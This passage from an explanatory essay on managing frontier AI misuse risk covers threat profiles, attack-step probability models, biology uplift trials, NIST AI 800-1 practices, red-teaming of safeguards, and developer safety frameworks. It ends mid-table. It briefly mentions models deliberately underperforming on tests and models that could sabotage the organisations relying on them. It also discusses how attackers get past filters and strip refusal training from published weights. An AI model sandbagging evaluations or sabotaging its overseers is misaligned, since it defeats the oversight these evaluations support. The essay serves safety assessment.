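A threat profile describes one way a model could contribute to harm. It covers who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability can appear in several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a government might both use a model to find software flaws, but the gang may want a quick ransom while the government may want to stay hidden in a network for years.

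For biological and chemical weapons, the institute suggests separate attacker profiles for an organised violent group with some funding, a lone scientist with advanced training, and an amateur with few resources. The choice of profile determines which tests are relevant. An experiment on whether novices can follow a basic laboratory procedure with a model's help helps assess the risk from the amateur, but not from the scientist, who already knows the procedure. The institute thinks detailed profiles are necessary mainly when a model may give attackers abilities they can't get elsewhere. Otherwise, developers can usually compare the model with similar ones already in use.

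*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the products that other companies build on it. Without a systematic list of scenarios, reassuring results may cover only the dangers that someone happened to think of.

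For each profile, the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of harm, in numbers or in words. The institute wants the estimate to account for how well society could defend itself and to cover only marginal risk, which has to be measured against a baseline.

The choice of baseline can change how much risk a model appears to add. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a model could be compared with a world without AI, with the models now available, or with models that competitors will probably release soon. If every developer includes its competitors' future models in the baseline, each can use the others to excuse a reckless release. Comparing only with current models can also hide a trend. Suppose an attack succeeds 4% of the time and each new model adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully claim that its model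 adds little, but after eight releases the attack succeeds 12% of the time. A developer could reveal the trend by also reporting the increase since a fixed date.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a model that "doubles" a risk may add very little if the original risk was tiny.

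### How close the test is to the misuse

In Appendix C of the misuse guideline, the institute sorts tests into five groups by how they relate to real misuse, but does not rank them as evidence. The last two columns of the table show what each kind of test can support if the evaluator ran it well.

| Relation to the misuse | Example | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | Breaking into a real computer system with permission | It can do the misuse task under similar conditions | It can't do it with this set-up, but might with better elicitation |
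| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent similar to a weapon | It probably can, if the proxy requires the same abilities | It probably can't with this set-up |
| Subtask | Fixing a simple flaw in a piece of malware | It can do one step, and the others remain unknown | It probably can't carry out the whole attack alone |
| Similar capabilities | Helping with ordinary work in a biology laboratory | Weak evidence that it can | Weak evidence that it can't |
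| Simpler task | Finding security flaws in short pieces of code | Almost no evidence that it can | Strong evidence that it can't |

Only a test that closely matches the dangerous task, or a good safe proxy for it, can support the claim that a model can do that task. Tests of subtasks and simpler tasks are mainly useful for showing that a model can't do it. Tests of similar capabilities are more useful for comparing models. If a new model scores no higher than an older one that people have used widely without serious misuse, that is some evidence that the new model is safe too.

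Failure on an easier task is the strongest reassurance. If every model that can do the misuse task can also do the easier one, a model that fails the easier one can't do the misuse task. Its success rate on the misuse task can't be higher than on the easier task, so an upper bound of 1% on the easier task also applies to the misuse task. The result also leaves more room for mistakes in elicitation, because a better prompt might be enough for a model that fails a close match to the misuse task, but is much less likely to be enough for one that fails something much easier.

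This argument depends on the task being easier for models, but evaluators usually judge difficulty by what people find easy. A model may write a complicated program correctly and then miscount the letters in a word. Evaluators can check this by looking for existing models that fail the supposedly easier task but pass the harder one. If there are any, the test can't provide this kind of reassurance. Failure is also uninformative if the model refused or deliberately underperformed. And a user may be able to supply what the model lacks. For example, if a model can't interpret a photograph of a cell culture, that hardly matters to a user who can.

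Leading models now pass so many of the easier tests that developers can seldom rely on this argument. In biology they have also passed some hard ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result in which the best model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on practical troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Such a score rules out the claim that the model knows too little to help. It doesn't establish that a novice with the model could make a virus, because the novice would also have to do the laboratory work.

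### Multiplying the steps of an attack

A chain of tasks can be much harder to complete than any of the tasks in it. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and an attacker without AI succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. The chance of completing the attack is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose a model raises the success rate of the third step from 0.2 to 0.6. The whole attack then succeeds 12% of the time, three times as often as before. If the model instead raises the first step from 0.8 to 0.96, the attack succeeds only 4.8% of the time. Even a perfect first step would bring the total to 5%, while a perfect third step would bring it to 20%. The attack's success rate is multiplied by the ratio of a step's new success rate to its old one, so help with the hardest step usually has the most room to increase the risk. An evaluator who tests only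 the first step could find near-perfect performance and still learn little about the danger.

The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, that the attacker gets one attempt at each, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. It also assumes that the model helps with only one step. The table shows how the example changes when some of these assumptions fail.

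| Assumption | Success without AI | Success with AI on the third step | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 4% | 12% | 3 times |
| The same half of attackers succeed at both the second and fourth steps | 8% | 24% | 3 times |
| The attacker can try the third step five times | 13.4% | 19.8% | 1.5 times |
| The attacker can also try another method for the third step, which works half the time | 12% | 16% | 1.3 times |

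If the second and fourth steps require the same skill, anyone who passes one will pass the other, so multiplying their separate rates understates the risk. The rate for the fourth step should instead be the pass rate among people who have already passed the second, which here is 1. Repeated attempts and alternative methods also raise the overall risk, but they reduce the model's contribution because they give the attacker other ways past the obstacle.

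The most doubtful assumption may be that a test score can stand in for a user's success rate, because a novice has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the work by hand.

### A check in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much language models help novices with real laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

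The five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a kind not known to cause disease. In the institute's terms, the trial was a safe proxy divided into subtasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

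Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, though this difference narrowly missed significance. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The exception was the final step of assembling the DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. The AI group asked for its materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

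This resembles helping with the first step in the four-step example. The models most clearly helped with a task that more than half of participants could do without AI, and they gave little help with one of the main obstacles.

Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. If AI made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would make completing all three nearly three times as likely, but the same statistical model gave an estimate of only 1.32 times for the whole core sequence. An estimate for a typical task is a poor guide to a whole sequence if AI helps with some steps much more than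 others.

The trial does not show that the models were useless to novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A stocked laboratory and a simplified DNA task made the work easier than a real attempt, but participants had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

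Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect with models from the same period, on biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two studies measured different things, so their ratios are not directly comparable, and only ten people did the written tests in Zhang's. Even so, anyone who predicted laboratory performance from the computer results would probably have greatly overestimated it.

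The studies suggest reasons for the difference. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

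Better models and more experienced users could change these results. The laboratory participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 available only towards the end. No published randomised laboratory trial seems to have tested models released in 2026, so the 1.4-fold estimate may not hold for them. A developer that uses it to argue that a current model is safe would be relying on evidence about much weaker systems.

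### Risk models that use benchmark scores

Even a reliable estimate of an attack's success rate covers only part of the risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, combine four factors to estimate the expected damage from a type of cyberattack:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

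Suppose ten groups each attempt the four-step attack once a year, with a 4% chance of success, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $400,000 a year. Raising the success rate to 12% increases this to $1.2 million. If the easier attack also attracts ten more groups, the expected damage doubles to $2.4 million. A capability evaluation could help estimate the change in the success rate, but would provide little evidence about how many new attackers to expect.

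Murray and colleagues built nine such models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. Following the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they first chose the scenarios and divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They then estimated the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, as a reference point, and finally how an AI system would change each factor. The chance that an attack succeeds is:

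P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here s₁ to sₙ stand for success at each step, and B is the hardest benchmark task that the AI system can complete. The vertical bar means "given", so each step's probability is conditional on success at the step before, and the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The researchers didn't ask experts to re-estimate steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This saved work and lost little accuracy, since raising such a step to 100% multiplies the overall success rate by at most 1.18.

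The benchmark scores come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software vulnerabilities. Murray and colleagues rejected most other cyber benchmarks, often because they use multiple-choice questions or are graded by a language model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked probabilities). Its catalogue of benchmarks is broader and includes SecQA, a set of over 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Such a test could help show that a model lacks basic knowledge, but would be weak evidence that it can carry out an attack.

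No formula converts a benchmark score into the probability that a step succeeds, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate it. Nine cybersecurity specialists did this for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each had to provide 50 estimates for this scenario alone, and they revised their estimates after discussing them. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

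In the ransomware scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of benchmark performance.

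In seven of the nine scenarios, the researchers estimated that the best AI systems of October 2025 would increase the risk if criminals had unrestricted access to them. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Neither benchmark measures social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts had to guess a model's skill at it from its performance on hacking tasks. The best models have also become much better at hacking since the study. Murray and colleagues also estimated the risk from a system that can reliably complete every task in both benchmarks, and those estimates are probably closer to the current situation.

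These risk models still help locate disagreements. Two experts who disagree about whether an AI model is "dangerous" may find that they agree about its technical ability but expect very different numbers of attackers. Data on criminal groups might settle that dispute, but more hacking tests would not.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer can set a threshold for what a model can do or for how much risk of harm the developer would accept. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through a dangerous procedure. A risk threshold might be a maximum increase in the yearly chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. Other industries often use risk thresholds. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

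Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds a better foundation than capability thresholds because harm is what society cares about. A model may pass a capability threshold without adding much risk, for instance if attackers can't get the necessary materials. Another may stay below every capability threshold but be dangerous because it combines several moderate abilities. Risk thresholds also let a developer compare different dangers in the same units. Without them, it might spend heavily on safeguards against a small biological risk and neglect a larger risk from hacking. Murray and colleagues add that a developer that measures only capability can't know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether the reduction is enough.

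The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks well enough. There have been few serious incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about hostile groups and weaknesses in national defences. A developer under commercial pressure can also choose optimistic assumptions until the estimate falls below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors to estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for any one of them to bias the overall estimate.

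People also disagree about how much risk to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits used in different industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have the most legitimate claim to set such limits for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with them.

They recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept a rise in the four-step attack's chance of success from 4% to at most 8%. If the model helps only with the third step, that step's success rate can rise to 40% before the attack reaches the limit, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08. The developer could then set its capability threshold at the point where 40% of novices with the model's help complete the third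 step, and use an uplift study to check whether the model reaches it.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the same attackers succeed at both the second and fourth steps, the attack already works 8% of the time without AI, and a four-percentage-point increase raises that to 12%. The third step's success rate may then rise only to 0.3. A cautious developer would use this lower figure until it knew how the steps were related.

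This compromise still seems right, since the researchers who made the most detailed cyber estimates attached a warning to them. But developers should estimate risk anyway. A developer who chooses a capability threshold is implicitly judging how much harm would follow at that level, and other people can challenge that judgement if the developer writes down the threat profile, the steps and the assumed probabilities. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause great harm and gave little thought to how likely this was. Neglecting likelihood can make thresholds too strict as well as too lax.

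Official guidance offers limited help with the missing estimates. Ziosi and colleagues write that the existing international standards for managing AI risk mainly address systems built for narrow purposes. They sort the open problems into those where scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where organisations fail to apply what is already known. Converting a test score into a likelihood of harm seems to need more scientific research. A developer does not need that research to list misuse scenarios, name the baseline and state which steps of an attack a test covers, and could do all three for its next model.

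## How should results decide safeguards and release?

The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's misuse guideline, NIST AI 800-1, sets out the most detailed official procedure for using a model's estimated risk to decide which safeguards to install and whether to release the model. The procedure begins before training. For each step, the institute suggests what to write down so that colleagues or outsiders can check the developer's work.

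| Practice | What the developer does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Matches expected capabilities to safeguards | How it chose the safeguards and why they should be adequate |
| 2.2 | Plans the resources, timetable and release decision | The planned safeguards and what it will do if they prove inadequate |
| 4.1 | Tests the model's capabilities | The tasks and results for each threat profile, the methods, and how the tasks relate to misuse |
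| 4.2 | Has a red team attack the safeguards | The team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, with a summary of the results |
| 5.1 | Installs safeguards in proportion to the risk | A list of the safeguards and the evidence that they work |
| 5.2 | Estimates the residual risk | The level of access in each planned release and the risk of each |
| 5.3 | Releases the model, or modifies, limits or delays the release | Why it considers the risk adequately managed and within its tolerance |

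Some of these records could help an attacker. The Software & Information Industry Association, a US trade body with nearly 400 members, raised this among other objections to the first draft in its letter *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). The second draft allows developers to share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

### Planning before training

In the four-step attack from the previous section, an attacker without AI succeeds 4% of the time, and a model that raises the success rate of the third step from 20% to 60% brings this to 12%. Suppose a developer expects its next model to give that much help, because similar models already come close. Under Practice 2.1, the developer should choose safeguards before training, weigh their drawbacks against their benefits, and set out the evidence that they will be adequate.

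Some safeguards are hard to add later, so developers have to decide before training whether to leave out data on viruses and toxins, for instance. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests leaving such data out but warns that this may not be enough. The model may still do well at dangerous tasks because of what it learned from other areas of biology, and someone who steals the weights could train it on the missing data. The model would also be somewhat less useful to researchers with good reasons to use it. The developer in the example might therefore keep the data and plan a filter that blocks questions about the third step.

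Under Practice 2.2, the developer also plans concrete steps in case later tests show that the safeguards are too weak. For example, it could commit to offering the model only to vetted customers until it has a better filter. This commitment is easier to make before training than afterwards, when the developer has spent money on training and may have given customers a release date.

The institute also wants developers to consider theft early, because a filter on an online service can't stop someone running a stolen copy of the model. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, the developer should train it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. This is probably the guideline's firmest advice to stop.

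### Testing the model and its safeguards

For Practice 4.1, the developer in the example could start with automated questions about the third step. If the model passes, or the results are unclear, the developer could then run an uplift study with a harmless version of the task. For chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises developers to err on the side of caution when tests give conflicting results.

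A developer can also skip the precise test and install the safeguards as if the model had the ability. This makes sense if the safeguards cost less than the study, or if the study would be dangerous. In *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a response to the guideline's second draft, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security fears that developers will feel pressure to run hazardous experiments to confirm that a red team has found something dangerous. It wants the guideline to advise plainly against making dangerous, transmissible organisms as a test.

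For Practice 4.2, the red team needs a definite goal, a measure of success and an incentive to try hard. It should know at least as much about the system as an attacker would, and the developer may have to waive terms of service that forbid such attempts. The developer should find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. If the team fails through ordinary chat but succeeds once it can fine-tune the model, the developer may be able to offer chat but should not yet offer fine-tuning.

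Red-team results are easy to misread if they count requests rather than attackers. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of requests for help with the third step. An attacker who sends ten requests, each with an independent 10% chance of getting through, has a 65% chance of getting at least one answer. The developer needs to know what share of attackers never get useful help. To measure this, it should give the red team as many tries as an attacker could make before the developer noticed and closed the account.

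### Residual risk and the margin of safety

Under Practice 5.1, developers should make safeguards proportionate to the risk and have evidence that the safeguards work before relying on them. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives an example for biology and chemistry with three levels of access. Ordinary scientific help, such as reviewing published research, may need only basic identity checks and monitoring. Help with laboratory work has many good uses but could also do serious harm, so the developer might also check that the user belongs to a recognised institution. Help with spreading a harmful agent has very few legitimate uses, so hardly anyone should get it.

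In Practice 5.2, the developer estimates the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If the safeguards stop a share b of attackers from getting the model's help, those attackers still succeed 4% of the time, and the rest succeed 12% of the time:

overall success = b × 4% + (1 − b) × 12%

If the safeguards stop 90% of attackers, overall success is 4.8%. If they stop only 70%, it is 6.4%. Suppose the developer will tolerate at most 5%, an invented figure stricter than the 8% limit in the previous section. Only the first set of safeguards passes, because meeting the 5% limit requires stopping at least 87.5% of attackers.

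The pass is narrow. If 10 out of 100 simulated attackers got help, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%. At the upper end, overall success would be 5.4%, above the 5% limit. With 100 out of 1,000, the upper end falls to about 12% and overall success stays just below the limit, but few developers could afford 1,000 realistic simulations.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argues that the second draft leaves open the key question of how developers will know which safeguards reduce risk. It suggests adding groups to uplift studies so that some participants use the model with safeguards and others without. In the example, 20% of people might complete the third step with only the internet, 60% with the unprotected model and 24% with the protected one. The developer would expect 24% if the safeguards stopped 90% of people from getting help, and this again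 gives an overall success rate of 4.8%. Such a study would also measure partial help, which a count of blocked attackers misses. But its participants might not try as hard as real attackers to defeat the filter, so the developer would still need a red team.

Estimates made before release can also become too optimistic as attackers learn new ways to use the model and get around its safeguards. The institute therefore suggests leaving a margin of safety. The table shows how overall success changes if twice as many attackers as expected get help, if the model raises success at the third step to 0.8 instead of 0.6, or both.

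| Share of attackers stopped, as estimated | Estimates correct | Twice as many get help | Model helps more than expected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.4% |
| 95% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 98% | 4.2% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Safeguards that stop 90% of attackers meet the 5% limit only if both estimates are right. At 95%, they still meet it with either mistake but not both, and at 98% they meet it even with both. The institute recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain, but doesn't specify how large. One way to choose the margin is to list the mistakes that seem plausible and make it large enough to cover them.

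In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute defined the margin as the gap between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance. The second draft defines it as the gap between the estimated risk and the actual risk. The first definition is more practical, because a developer can choose how far below its tolerance to stay but can't choose how wrong its estimate will be. A developer that prefers the second definition can raise its estimate to allow for likely errors and then compare the higher figure with its tolerance.

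### Release, limit or delay

Under Practice 5.3, the developer considers changing or delaying the release if the risk is still too high. The developer whose safeguards stop only 70% of attackers could improve the filter, or take more time to find out whether 6.4% overestimates the risk. It could also restrict access. If identity checks keep out two-thirds of the attackers who would otherwise get help, the share who get it falls from 30% to 10%, and overall success falls to 4.8%, just within the limit.

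The U.S. AI Safety Institute also suggests forms of release that provide real-world evidence without much risk. For example, if a model can find software flaws, its developer could first release it to security professionals, who would repair some of those flaws before the public got access. The developer would also see how useful the model is in practice.

In the first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute listed cancelling the release as another option. It dropped cancellation from Practice 5.3 in the second draft, although an appendix still mentions withdrawing a released model and delaying the development of a new one. The omission is a pity, because a developer may find that no available safeguard is good enough, and a delay with no end date leaves customers and staff unsure whether the model will be released.

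### Publishing the weights

So far the developer has run the model itself. If it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters, identity checks or monitoring. Refusal training stays in the model, but people can remove it. *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, by Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, cites several studies of this. In the example, the share of attackers stopped could fall to zero and overall success could rise to 12%. The developer should therefore compare its limit with the risk of the unprotected model, which it has tested with fine-tuning. That risk may be over the limit even if the model is acceptable as an online service.

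Protections outside the model still work. The U.S. AI Safety Institute encourages developers to cooperate with companies that make DNA to order, so that these companies can better detect dangerous orders. If such checks cut the success rate of the fourth step from 0.5 to 0.25, an attacker with the unprotected model succeeds 6% of the time instead of 12%, which is still above the limit.

Publishing a model may also add little risk if attackers can already download an equally helpful one. SIIA supports judging open models by this added, or marginal, risk. It quotes a US government report that recommends the same approach so that open models don't face stricter limits than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. Similar benchmark scores alone don't show that two models are equally helpful to an attacker.

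A mistake is also much harder to correct after a model's weights are published. A developer that starts with an online service can run it for three months, for example, and then withdraw the model or publish the weights, depending on whether problems appear. Published weights can't be withdrawn, so the institute recommends considering an online service first. The trial is imperfect because the service's safeguards prevent some of the misuse that a download would allow, but it is usually worth waiting a few months to keep both options open.

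Schuett and colleagues go further and advise developers not to publish the weights of models that are more capable than any existing model. But they recognise that open models help researchers, allow outside scrutiny and spread control over AI more widely. SIIA objected to the first draft's advice that developers should widen access only when they have adequately managed the risk. It considered this extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for one that publishes weights.

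SIIA is right that such a developer can't rely on monitoring, but the developer can still show that the unprotected model adds little risk. If it can't show this, it probably shouldn't publish the model. NIST says the second draft takes more account of open models, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The draft still warns that publication is hard to reverse.

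### When to test again

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sets no timetable for repeating tests after release, but much of its advice implies that results can become outdated. If a developer adds safeguards after a bad result, it should consider another round of red-teaming. If the developer plans to admit more users or let customers fine-tune the model, it needs a new estimate of the residual risk, because the old one was for a different kind of release.

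Events outside the company can also make a result out of date. Suppose safeguards that stopped 95% of attackers stop only 80% after a new trick spreads online. Overall success rises from 4.4% to 5.6%, and the developer has to act even though the model hasn't changed. To catch such problems early, the institute recommends that developers monitor for misuse, reward people who report flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith.

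Monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. This is one of the main concerns that the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, raises in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, its response to the second draft. CDT recommends methods that show developers only anonymous, combined data on what users ask. These data could reveal that a trick is spreading, but a developer would probably need more detail to identify the people using it.

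A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, but new tests of the model are still useful. The institute suggests using evidence of misuse to guide decisions about future models. The developer could also warn the people most at risk, such as the makers of software that the model can attack.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The U.S. AI Safety Institute sets no numerical limit like the 5% in the example. It leaves each developer to decide how much risk to tolerate, given its legal duties and the benefits it expects. The institute was stricter in its first draft, where it asked developers to define and record a risk threshold for each threat profile. In the second draft, developers have to explain why the risk is within their tolerance, but the institute doesn't explicitly ask them in any of the practices to record that tolerance.

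The main reason not to specify a number is that risk estimates are still so unreliable. Schuett and colleagues therefore objected to the first draft's plan to base release decisions on risk thresholds, and preferred capability thresholds with adequate safeguards for each. Practice 2.1 in the second draft is close to this. Schuett and colleagues also proposed "red lines", capabilities so dangerous that no safeguard would make them acceptable.

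Models also differ too much for a single rule to suit them all. Schuett and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers had released at least 180 models that met the guideline's definition by size and training method, though they thought few, if any, posed serious risks. They wanted the most demanding practices to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but they acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability.

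SIIA, also responding to the first draft, opposed treating all models alike, because developers offer access ranging from a chat service to full weights and training data. It wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists, because lawmakers sometimes write NIST's guidance into law, as Colorado had done, and advice that developers can't yet follow could become a legal duty. SIIA represents companies that would have to comply, but the concern is reasonable, and it would apply even more to a number chosen too early.

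Leaving the decision to developers is a problem because they receive much of the benefit from a release, while other people bear most of the harm. Suppose two companies have the same model, with safeguards that stop 70% of attackers. A company that tolerates 5% must hold the model back, while one that tolerates 7% can release it, and both have followed the guideline. The institute also lets developers revise their planned safeguards if their tolerance changes, for example because the expected benefits have increased. A company could use this to justify weaker safeguards for a model it expects to be more profitable. Even SIIA called a developer's own risk tolerance "subjective", though its main worry was that people would expect developers to reduce the risk to zero.

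Commenters on the second draft did not ask for a universal limit either. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to link safeguards to levels of risk or harm. Doing so would give developers a common scale and make it harder to choose weak safeguards for a severe danger, but someone would still have to decide where each level begins.

CDT welcomed the advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. It wanted developers to consult independent experts throughout, including social scientists who study how criminals behave, because employees have a strong interest in the outcome. It also asked the institute to explain the purpose of each record, since vague documents are often of little use to their intended readers. A developer could satisfy Practice 5.3 with a single confident sentence that would not help an outsider judge the decision.

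The institute could meet many of these objections by asking developers to record their risk tolerance before testing, in whatever terms they can defend, and to explain any later change. The institute would not have to choose a number, because each company would still set its own limit. But outsiders with access to the record could tell whether a company had changed its limit to fit the results. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice already agree to define in advance their criteria for accepting risk.

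### Safety cases

A developer could keep every record in the guideline and still not explain why the records together justify a release. Schuett and colleagues recommended that developers of the most capable models also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Safety cases are common in nuclear energy and aviation. The developer starts with the conclusion, breaks it into claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each.

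In the running example, the conclusion might be that releasing the model as an online service will keep the attack's success rate below 5%.

| Claim | Evidence | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers without the model succeed 4% of the time | Past attacks and expert estimates | A new tool that makes the attack easier |
| Attackers with the model's help succeed at most 12% of the time | An uplift study on the third step | Help with other steps |
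| The safeguards stop at least 95% of attackers at release | Red-teaming and an uplift study with safeguards on | A red team with more time or skill |
| The developer will fix any new weakness before more than 10% of attackers can get help | Monitoring records and practice drills | A slow response in a drill |

If all four claims are true, the success rate stays at or below 4.8%. Readers who doubt the conclusion can look for the weakest claim. They might notice that the uplift study covered only the third step. If the model also raised the chance of completing the second step from 0.5 to 0.75, attackers with its help would succeed 18% of the time. With 10% of attackers getting help, the overall rate would be 5.4%, and the argument would fail. A list of completed tests might not have revealed this gap.

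Schuett and colleagues suggest that developers start with a simpler safety case, which would argue that a model below certain capability thresholds poses no unacceptable risk and that the new model is below them. Later safety cases could be more specific to each release. The developer should have the argument reviewed internally, with outside help where appropriate, and publish as much of the argument as is safe. It should also state what would invalidate the argument, so that the developer and its customers know when to test again.

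A safety case is only as good as its evidence, which includes the same uncertain estimates that any other method uses, and someone still has to choose the 5%. Its author usually works for the company that wants to release the model and may overlook inconvenient results, so the company should also ask someone to argue against it. Safeguards for AI models can also fail faster than most parts of a power station or an aircraft, because one person can find a way around them and share it with thousands of others the same day.

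The institute did not add safety cases to its practices in the second draft, but it does ask developers for parts of one. They explain why their planned safeguards should be adequate (Practice 2.1) and why the final risk is acceptable (Practice 5.3). A developer that wanted to write a safety case could start by connecting these two explanations to its test results.

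## What have developers done when a threshold was near?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make release decisions under their own safety frameworks rather than the U.S. AI Safety Institute's procedure. Each company can change its framework at any time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to judge several models that were at or near a threshold, and test scores were decisive in few of those cases.

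### The three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

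OpenAI starts with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads the results and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming by experts. A score alone doesn't decide the rating, because the group also uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework, which dates from April 2025, was still the foundation of its approach.

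The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two are for chemical and biological weapons, one is for models that could sabotage the organisations that rely on them, and one is for the automation of AI research. There is no threshold for hacking. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that sets out the evidence, the remaining risk and the company's reasons for thinking that the benefits justify that risk.

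Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, for some dangers, lower "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe. The company also sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model triggers an alert but the company decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the original threshold was too low, but a company in a hurry could also move a threshold that was set correctly.

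| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
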